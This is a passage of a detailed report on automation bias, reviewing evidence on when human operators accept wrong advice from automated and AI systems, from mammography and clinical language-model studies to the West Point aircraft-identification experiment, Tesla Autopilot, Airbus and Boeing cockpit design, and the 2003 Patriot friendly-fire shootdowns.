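Direct measurements of the effect of time pressure are much scarcer. Goddard planned to give half of her GPs about 20 to 30 seconds for each decision and the other half as long as they liked. She calculated that she needed 72 participants for a reasonable chance of detecting an effect, but only 26 took part, and she dropped the comparison. To justify her plan, she cited Rieskamp (2008), in which time pressure had a large effect on people's use of mental shortcuts in general. Time pressure may not affect their acceptance of a machine's answers in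 the same way.

If the job allows less time than a competent operator needs to check the machine's output, errors will get through however careful the operator is. An assessor can conclude this without an experiment on time pressure.

### How much of the decision the system makes

Automation can help at different stages of a decision. In a hospital, one system might flag abnormal symptoms, another might combine them into a diagnosis, another might recommend a treatment, and an automated infusion pump might deliver it. Human factors researchers say the degree of automation rises as a system takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

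Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, because few of the experiments reported effect sizes. A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (0.51, from 16 studies), but with worse performance when it failed completely and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine studies). Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall.

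The drop seemed steepest when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that spanned this step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation, so that they can take over more easily. The landing-sequence assistant is on the riskier side of this step because it proposes an order instead of only predicting when each aircraft will arrive.

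The rank correlation of −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both were by members of the meta-analysis team. A rank correlation also shows how consistently one condition came out below another but not by how much, so the difference could be large or small in practice.

These results also differ from automation bias because an operator knows when the machine has broken down completely and has to do the work alone, whereas an operator affected by automation bias doesn't realise that anything is wrong. Onnasch and colleagues counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost situation awareness, together with other measures such as questionnaires. Across 11 studies, the correlation between the degree of automation and situation awareness was −0.29. Five of the studies showed a loss, four no effect and two an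 improvement.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to complex workplaces. All but four of the 18 experiments used students. The meta-analysis found no sign that using experts changed the trade-off, but it included only three studies with experts, too few to rule out an effect. One study of air traffic control, by Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), found no relationship between the degree of automation and any of its measures.

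Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection in an exchange with Kaber, whose own experiments are among the 18. They doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and their behavior emerges from many interactions that a laboratory task leaves out. They prefer to study real work settings and draw design principles from them. When Kaber raised the inconsistent trends in individual experiments, they pointed to the larger body of research in the meta-analysis, whose selection criteria they consider reasonable. They therefore object mainly to using the results for prediction.

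Jamieson and Skraaning are right that a correlation from student experiments can't supply an error rate for a control room, but an assessor can still use it to decide where to look for risk. If a new version of a system recommends actions where the old one only displayed information, the evidence is enough to justify a new test with operators, even if the software's accuracy hasn't changed.

### Wrong advice from language models

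Current AI systems combine several of these conditions. A language model can give a diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and a treatment plan in one answer, and a doctor may need to check each part separately. The model's fluent, assured wording might also convey more confidence than the answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern, but none of the studies in the review tested whether generative models cause more automation bias than older systems do.

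*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art language model for diagnostic reasoning showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of AI advice in general, with 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct ones reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, because probability could increase that much only if participants had been right less than 10 percent of the time without help.

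Using a model can also make people more confident in wrong answers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. This is a concern for teams that rely on doctors to ask for a second opinion when they feel unsure, because doctors who switch to a wrong answer after using the model may no longer feel unsure.

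Other trials suggest too little reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. If the physicians had copied its answers, they should have improved. The copilot study itself used a spoken assistant that made suggestions while the physician was still questioning a simulated patient, and it reported a sign of over-reliance. Both results can be true, because a physician may ignore good advice on one case and accept bad advice on another.

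The best counter-evidence comes from a randomised trial in real consultations, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot that assisted consultations as patients moved from primary to specialist care. The researchers concluded that physicians had not directly adopted the chatbot's content, because a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA from those of physicians who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

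This result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but less so about whether physicians catch errors. As far as this analysis shows, the trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, and if PreA's assessments were mostly sound, the notes would look alike whether or not physicians checked the assessments. A comparison of whole groups could also miss a few physicians who accepted serious mistakes. The trial shows that a chatbot can assist consultations without visibly changing how physicians decide, but the evidence on what can happen when it fails comes from the experiments with wrong advice.

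All of these studies concern people who receive advice, not people who supervise AI agents. Agents carry out tasks in several steps and may ask for approval before an action such as deleting a file or sending a payment. Approving these actions has several features that raise the risk in other settings. The agent has already chosen the action, most requests are probably harmless, and judging one properly may require the user to reconstruct what the agent has done so far. It is reasonable to expect many careless approvals, but an assessor should measure the rate, because it can't be inferred from results for mammograms or prescriptions.

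### Why combinations matter

Two conditions together can be worse than the sum of their separate effects. If errors become ten times rarer, an operator finds a tenth as many per hour of checking. If each check also takes twice as long, the operator finds only a twentieth as many. If a second task also needs attention, checking may soon seem like a waste of time, even though each change looked tolerable by itself.

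The clearest test of a combination is the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which steady reliability had a substantial effect on people with several tasks but none on people with one. The driving review also suggests that automation and other tasks together reduce situation awareness. But combinations don't always increase the risk. Interruptions did not increase the effect of wrong advice on medical students, and the number of concurrent tasks made no apparent difference to the lumberjack effect.

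Most other combinations remain untested in these studies. Goddard's original design would have crossed time pressure with task difficulty, but a shortage of GPs prevented that comparison. Testing three or four conditions together would take many more participants, especially if the errors are rare. An assessor therefore shouldn't add up separate scores for each condition and treat the total as a prediction. It is better to test the combinations that occur in the real job, such as a controller handling heavy traffic with an assistant that has worked for months and a wrong aircraft type on a second screen.

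The risk is highest when people must monitor a consistently reliable system while doing other work, judging by both the size of the effect and the quality of the evidence. Outputs that take a lot of effort to check rank a close second. The measured effects are larger for these outputs, but there is less evidence that the effort of checking causes them.

| Rank and condition | Size of effect | Strength of evidence | Settings tested |
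|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring a steadily reliable system alongside other tasks | Substantially worse detection of failures after about 20 minutes; no effect of reliability when monitoring was the only task | Fairly strong for omission errors, from controlled experiments and related driving studies | Flight and driving |
| 2. Outputs that are costly to check | Correct mammogram ratings 37 to 60 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones; no comparison with an output that was easy to check | Moderate; a systematic review supports the link, but few studies had significance tests against a control | Mainly diagnosis |
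| 3. Rare errors, especially the first failure | Severely impaired monitoring at realistic reliability; no agreed figure for the first failure alone | Moderate; most experiments use far more errors than real systems make | Mainly flight simulation |
| 4. A system that chooses the action | Rank correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown in two studies, against −0.34 in all nine | Moderate for breakdowns, weak for wrong advice; Jamieson and Skraaning dispute its use in complex work | Mostly laboratory simulations with students |
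| 5. Time pressure | No reliable figure for automation bias | Weak; plausible reasoning and indirect evidence | Clinical work, and general studies of mental shortcuts |
| 6. Task complexity and interruptions | No effect in a direct test | Mixed; one experiment conflicts with the review's link to cognitive load | Simulated prescribing |

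## Which operators are most at risk

Two people doing the same job with the same system can differ greatly in how many of its errors they catch. The best-supported explanation is skill at the task, which protects fairly well against false alarms but much less against problems the system fails to flag. Knowledge of AI, confidence and training may also matter, but the evidence is weaker, partly because researchers have rarely separated them from skill.

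### Experience at the task

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), which reports the experiment described in the last section, compared radiologists at three levels of experience. All three groups were almost equally accurate when the supposed AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the moderately experienced group rated 24.8 percent of mammograms correctly, much closer to the inexperienced group's 19.8 percent than to the very experienced group's 45.5 percent. A hospital that tested the system only on cases it got right would therefore miss the effect of experience.

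Moderate experience made radiologists less easily swayed by suggestions that overstated the suspicion of cancer. On the researchers' measure of this bias, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced group 2.4 and the very experienced group 1.2.

A later study of a commercial AI program found a similar pattern for false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, with and without the program. On half of the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. The inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at these places in 19 of 30 ratings without the program, but in only 7 with it. The moderately experienced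 went from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and the very experienced stayed at 19.

The inexperienced radiologists also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms, compared with 9 when they worked alone. But they gained the most from the program. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69 to 100 percent, while their more experienced colleagues found nearly all of them without help. A hospital that kept the program away from beginners to prevent automation bias would lose most of the program's benefit.

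Students were also more vulnerable in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study. Correct feedback from an AI improved their accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, about the same as for all participants, but wrong feedback reduced it by 9.6 points, twice the 4.8-point fall among all participants.

Experience seems to help less when the system misses something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median share of these cancers that readers detected fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it.

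On another 14 cases, the AI wrongly suspected cancer in healthy women. The readers correctly cleared 39 percent of these cases with the AI, up from 21 percent without it. An experienced reader can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but has nothing to inspect when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked. Eye tracking also suggests that the readers searched a little less when the AI missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without the AI.

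Another possible explanation is that the readers simply became less willing to call women back for further tests in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The AI round always came second, so the order could have contributed. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes the work as a pilot study whose authors urge caution in interpreting it. The study also had no beginners for comparison, so it doesn't show how much 14 years of experience helped, only that it was not enough.

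Even an operator who knows the right answer may not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents classified breast images and chose the next step for each patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, their choice of next step followed it in 19.4 percent of the cases they had classified correctly. A test that recorded only their classifications would have missed these errors.

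### Experts and paid online participants

Many experiments on automation bias use people who would never operate the system being tested. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that this may explain why results conflict. Of the studies they reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of those that found it used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, on unfamiliar tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave people with relevant expertise a task that was not part of their work. Three had experts do a realistic version of their own job, and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.) All four studies that found no bias also gave experts a realistic task.

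Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no stake in a task do as little as possible, and that online workers want to finish quickly because they are paid by the task. That is plausible, but most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present condition. Counting studies for and against also doesn't account for their size or the strength of the effects they found.

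In the radiology experiments, wrong output badly affected even professionals reading the kind of image they read at work. In another study, by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice about a third of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The rate was similar whether they saw the advice before reading the image (65 of 180 cases) or after (61 of 180).

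No patient's health depended on these readings, so the radiologists may have taken less care than they would in a clinic, but the same is true of most experiments in which experts did well. An assessor should distrust an error rate measured on online workers, but can't assume that experts will have a low one. Checking a machine's output can take a lot of effort even when the task is familiar, as it does with mammograms.

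### The West Point experiment

Until recently, little of this research studied soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports what it calls the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public who were also aged about 18 to 25 and had attended university. The cadets took part in May 2025, and the public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

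Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most real rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. In the rest, they got no advice and could not revise it. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

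The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder ones a key feature of the aircraft was hidden and nobody could check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these easier rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent for the public (143 of 1,592).

Because these totals include rounds in which the AI was right, the researchers also analysed the wrong-advice rounds separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The estimated rates were then 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), with no overlap between the intervals.

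The public also did poorly at the task itself, identifying 52 percent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, which is close to chance, while the cadets identified 77 percent. Many members of the public were probably guessing, so some of their switches may have been reasonable. The cadets presumably started with more correct answers that they could abandon after wrong advice, which makes their low rate of switching more impressive.

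Kahn and colleagues found no significant difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and the public. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, and the public did so in 45.1 percent. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

That conclusion is doubtful. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, as the random assignment implies, 45 percent of all rounds would be about nine in ten of the rounds with a correct recommendation. The count apparently includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those who already agreed with the AI. The count could also hide a difference between the groups, because the more skilled cadets would have had fewer wrong answers to correct. The experiment provides useful evidence on automation bias, but little on aversion.

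#### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues credit West Point's military education and its teaching on AI, although they acknowledge they can't prove this. Some of the results fit their explanation. The cadets knew more about AI. They also gave more weight to a better-tested adviser, as people with calibrated trust should, switching answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. That description made almost no difference to the matched public sample.

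But in the analysis of wrong advice, being a cadet was the only factor that significantly predicted fewer errors. AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex did not. So the experiment doesn't show why the cadets made fewer errors. They may have taken the task more seriously, because they expect to use such systems as officers and the director of their course invited them. They were also volunteers (45 percent of those invited completed the survey), and they all studied in one country.

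The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. The researchers argue that it doesn't matter because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But people's willingness to follow an AI may have changed after chatbots became common, even if their ability to identify aircraft hadn't.

#### What the survey cannot show about combat

The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody could die from a wrong answer. The cadets were not exhausted or under fire, and each decided alone, without a crew or standing procedures like those of the Patriot missile units in the next section. The advice was wrong so often that no cadet saw the long run of correct advice that makes operators stop checking.

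Participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but a targeting system may show its answer first. The survey also could not measure omission errors, such as overlooking an enemy aircraft that the system had not reported.

The cadets' 8.3 percent error rate therefore does not predict the rate in a combat unit. The comparison with the public is more informative. A convenience sample of young civilians would have given an error rate more than twice as high, which is a good reason to use representative operators in defence tests.

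### Knowledge of AI and self-confidence

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study that used the same task and surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, because of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They expected people with no knowledge of AI to be wary of it and people with a lot to know its limits.

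The researchers scored each person's "AI background" from familiarity with the subject, experience using AI or programming, and two factual questions. As they had predicted, the estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice rose and then fell as background increased. It was 20 percent for people with the lowest background, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the highest level.

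The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, although it is often taken to show automation bias. A lower rate among people with the most AI background could mean that they resist bad advice or that they ignore good advice. But the study also found that, among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of these switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. That suggests knowledge helps people choose when to follow the AI.

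There is little evidence about people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both factual questions correctly. The West Point analysis found no relationship between AI background and accepting wrong advice, but it tested only for a straight-line trend and could have missed a curve. Both studies compare different people at one moment, so they can't show what happens when one person learns more. A short introductory course might make a wary operator overconfident, but this is unproven.

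Self-confidence is even harder to isolate. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people with perfect scores. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence because participants had seen how well they did. But the score also measures skill, and skilled people have less reason to change their answers.

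Chong and colleagues (2022) found that people often blame themselves for poor results and go on relying on an AI that performs badly. Too much self-confidence, on the other hand, can lead people to reject good advice. An assessor needs to know whether operators are confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. The simplest way to find out is to ask for a confidence rating with each answer in a test and compare the ratings with the results.

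### Tesla's Autopilot and beliefs about the system

Someone can know a lot about AI in general and still be wrong about what a particular product can do. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the best-known example, Tesla's Autopilot, as a case study in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

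In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed a nearly three-year investigation of Autopilot. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The regulator identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver was not in control.

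Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software to warn inattentive drivers more strongly. When the regulator closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall was adequate, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

The investigation is strong evidence that drivers misused the system, but weaker evidence of why, because crash data can show that a driver failed to brake but not what the driver believed. Some drivers may have known the system's limits and stopped paying attention after months of uneventful trips. A clearer name and a better manual would help a driver who misunderstands the system, but probably not one who is bored.

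Professional operators usually get more instruction than car buyers, and there are sensible proposals for what it should cover. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch suggests teaching users how a system reaches its results and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to read the image before opening the AI's output and to note every disagreement. After a year, the notes would show where the tool fails on a department's own patients.

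Neither proposal comes with a test of whether it reduces errors. A proper test would randomly assign similar operators to receive the training or not, then compare how many seeded errors each group accepted. Until someone has tested a course this way, an assessor shouldn't lower a risk rating just because the operators have completed it. It is better to test the operators after they finish the training.

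### Whether questionnaires predict behavior

The West Point experiment gives little reason to expect that a questionnaire about general attitudes to AI could identify complacent operators before they start work. After the task, participants rated how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that AI is exciting, dangerous or sinister. Their combined trust scores did not predict whether they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' average score was slightly higher than the public's (0.61 compared with 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets made less than half as many errors.

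This questionnaire measured attitudes to AI, not complacency, so a specialised complacency scale might do better. Given this result, though, the supplier of such a scale should have to show that it works.

Narrower questions may be more promising. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, more of the public sample agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 percentage points, while more of the cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points. The error rates would lead one to expect a difference in this direction, but two group averages can't establish that the question identifies which individuals are at risk.

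Answers to Skitka's question about off-loading responsibility correlated more strongly with errors, but she asked it after the flights, so the answers did not predict the errors. A low opinion of a system also does not guarantee that people will use it carefully, since Gaube's radiologists relied on advice they rated as poor.

On this evidence, an employer shouldn't use a questionnaire to select operators or to excuse them from testing. To validate one, a researcher would give it to operators before a test with seeded errors, then check in a second group whether the scores predict who misses the errors. A questionnaire can still help explain a test result. An operator who misses errors because they believe the system never makes any may need better information, while one who knows it makes errors but misses them anyway may need more time or a different display.

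### What to record about the intended operators

Job titles and years of service are the easiest facts to collect, but they are poor substitutes for measured skill, as the experienced breast screening readers showed. For each group of people who will use the system, including new recruits and temporary staff, an assessor should record:

- how accurately they do the task without the system, especially on the kinds of case where the system tends to fail
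- how much experience they have with the task, with this system and with earlier systems that looked similar
- what they think the system can and can't do, tested by asking them to predict its performance on specific cases
- how confident they are in individual answers, and how often they are right at each level of confidence
- what training they have had, how long ago, and whether it let them see the system fail
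- how the test participants differ from them, for example in motivation, pay or what is at stake.

The assessor should then report false alarms and missed problems separately for each group. If half of the controllers using the landing-sequence assistant are trainees, an overall average could make the trainees look safer than they are. And veterans who do well at catching wrong recommendations might still miss a fuel shortage when the assistant gives no alert.

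## How interfaces, crews and organisations change the risk

A controller who catches most of the landing-sequence assistant's errors in a test may still miss them at work, where other people and system changes affect what the controller sees and does. For example, a colleague may already have approved the sequence, or an update may have changed how the assistant builds it. A test of one operator at one console can easily miss these effects.

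### Displays that hide uncertainty or the system's mode

Suppose the assistant has no aircraft type for one flight and fills in the most common one. If the display shows only the finished sequence, that flight's place in it looks as reliable as the others, and the controller has no reason to check it first. Marking the guessed type would show the controller where an error is most likely.

Several studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed propose showing uncertainty for this reason, but that may not be enough. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted more wrong recommendations from the less demanding systems, one of which displayed an uncertainty estimate.

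A display can also reduce checking by combining the evidence into a single score. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 people select job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who saw a single matching score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions were not significantly worse, so a test that scored only decisions would not have detected the difference in checking.

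Many systems also have several modes, which determine how much the machine does by itself. Kahn and colleagues describe the modes of Patriot, a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats and leaves the decision to fire to its crew. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it. A crew that does nothing therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode. If a tester tells the operator which mode the system is in, the test can't show whether the operator would have known the mode after a shift change.

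### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Romeo and Conti found that explanations often increase trust in an AI without helping people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An explanation should help an operator spot a bad recommendation. For example, if the assistant justified a short gap by giving the wrong aircraft type, a controller who knew the real type would see the mistake.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps in a study of 92 radiologists reading mammograms. The heatmaps highlighted areas of an image to explain an AI's suggestion, and they improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The groups did not differ significantly overall, so this result is weak by itself. Naiseh and colleagues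 (2023) tried four kinds of explanation with 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none significantly improved how well they detected wrong recommendations.

Changing the length of an AI's explanations does not easily fix automation bias. In a personnel selection task with 1,403 participants, Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations increased mental load. But Jacobs and colleagues (2021) tested 220 psychiatrists and found that, when the AI was wrong, very simple explanations were the most misleading.

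The main contrary result comes from the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. This suggests that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check. A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but it doesn't make it easier to decide whether the highlighted area is cancer. If the landing-sequence assistant displayed the aircraft type it had used next to the type in the flight plan, the controller could compare them at a glance.

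A test with one operator can detect this effect if it includes wrong recommendations with plausible explanations. But a short test can't show whether people will still read the explanations after a year or just feel reassured that they are there.

### Airbus and Boeing

Kahn and colleagues use Airbus and Boeing, the two large aircraft manufacturers, as their example of how design affects automation bias. The companies differ on whether the pilot or the software should have final authority. Airbus sets "hard" limits. The pilot can manoeuvre freely within the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft can fly safely, but the software blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside it. Boeing sets "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them override the software.

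Hard limits protect against a pilot's mistake but could block a pilot who is right when the software is wrong. Soft limits let the pilot override the software, even when the pilot is wrong. Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches successful when the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them well. More human control is not always safer. During catapult launches from US aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely, according to Perry World House.

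Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after losing its protection against stalling. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The stall protection also depends on valid speed data, so the pilots lost it at about the same time. They then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, even though a computer voice called out "stall". According to Kahn and colleagues, a flurry of other alerts made it extremely hard to recognise what was happening.

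The pilots had a correct warning and failed to act on it, so this was not a typical case of automation bias. Still, the automation may have contributed by making stalls so rare that pilots had little experience of them. A test that introduces one fault at a time, to a pilot who expects it, would not reproduce the confusion of several alerts at once.

Boeing's soft limits let pilots override automation, but this is of little use if pilots don't understand what they need to override. Boeing had added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to keep the aircraft stable and help prevent stalls. Problems with MCAS led to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Pilots could override MCAS, but Boeing had not explained the change to them well, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis.

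### Software updates

A software update can suddenly make an experienced operator's knowledge wrong. Tesla drivers, for example, can receive new driver-assistance functions over the air, with written notes that they don't have to read. Kahn and colleagues point out that no exam or certification accompanies these updates.

A crew's job can also change so gradually that nobody notices how different it has become. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how upgrades over about 25 years turned Patriot missile crews from operators of a weapon into supervisors of an automatic one, while their training and procedures did not keep pace. Army evaluators later concluded that one software upgrade demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

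Improving an automated system can increase the risk. Suppose an update gives the landing-sequence assistant a fuel alert that works only for aircraft that transmit their fuel level digitally. Controllers who hear about the new alert may pay less attention to radio calls from all aircraft, including those the alert doesn't cover.

Test participants have usually just been trained on the version being tested, so they don't reveal this problem. An assessor should include people who learned on the previous version and give them only the instructions that real users will get. A pass on one version is weak evidence about the next if the update changes what the operator has to check.

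### Loss of skill

An operator who rarely does a task by hand may lose the skill needed to notice when the machine does it wrong. Critics of Airbus's approach raised this concern after the Air France crash.

Automation is not the only cause of skill loss. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills that Patriot's tactical control officers needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training that focused mainly on ballistic missiles. The officers had lost practice because the Army had changed its priorities, and a lower level of automation would not have restored it.

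The evidence on skill loss is weaker than the evidence on wrong advice. Romeo and Conti mention skill loss as a risk when discussing the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, but that study did not follow radiologists over time. To measure skill loss, a researcher would have to test the same operators without the system, once before they start using it and again months or years later.

An acceptance test is particularly likely to underestimate this effect because the first users of a new system learned the job without it. Ten years later, many of their replacements may never have done the job by hand, so a good test result may not apply to them.

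### Second checkers and shared errors

Organisations often add a second person to catch what the first one misses. If each of two people misses 20 percent of the machine's errors and they check independently, both will miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). But the second person may see the first one's approval and skip the check. If this happens three quarters of the time, the second person misses 80 percent of the errors that the first let through (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2), so 16 percent of all the machine's errors get past both (0.2 × 0.8).

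The first person may also check less carefully because someone else will look later. If the first person's miss rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, and the second person misses 80 percent of the remaining errors, 24 percent of all errors get past both. One careful checker would miss only 20 percent. These figures are illustrative, but Harkins and Szymanski's experiment on social loafing suggests that the concern is realistic.

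Reminding people that they are responsible may not help much. In the study by Kupfer and colleagues, stressing responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly people checked, but telling them that the AI could make errors led to more checking.

A person also catches fewer of a machine's errors when both find the same cases difficult. Suppose an AI misses 10 percent of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 20 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss 2 percent of cancers. If the AI misses only faint tumours that the radiologist would miss too, both will miss 10 percent, even if the radiologist never defers to the AI. Multiplying the two error rates would then understate the share of cancers that both miss by a factor of five.

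Testing one operator does not show how a second would behave after seeing the first one's approval. Testing with invented errors can also be misleading, because the tester may choose errors that are obvious to a person. The system's real errors, especially those made with poor data, are more likely to occur in cases that people also find hard.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot's task was to defend against ballistic missiles. It had no general air defence role, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to Hawley, US units made 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft and killed three people.

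The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the board of inquiry's findings on the first shootdown, which happened on 22 March. A Patriot battery tracked a British Tornado as the aircraft began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The battery crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to an automatic radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

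In another incident during the war, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, according to the U.S. Army (2004), but nobody was hurt.

The second shootdown, on 2 April, involved more people. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes it, based on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot.

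Each report seemed to confirm the others, but if all three mistakes had the same cause, the three reports were no better evidence than one. The summary does not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile, so it is unclear how independent their judgements were. Testing each crew separately would not have shown how their confidence grew as the reports came in.

#### Rules, training and missing evidence

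The British board found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, but that those rules did not do enough to prevent an attack on a friendly aircraft. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

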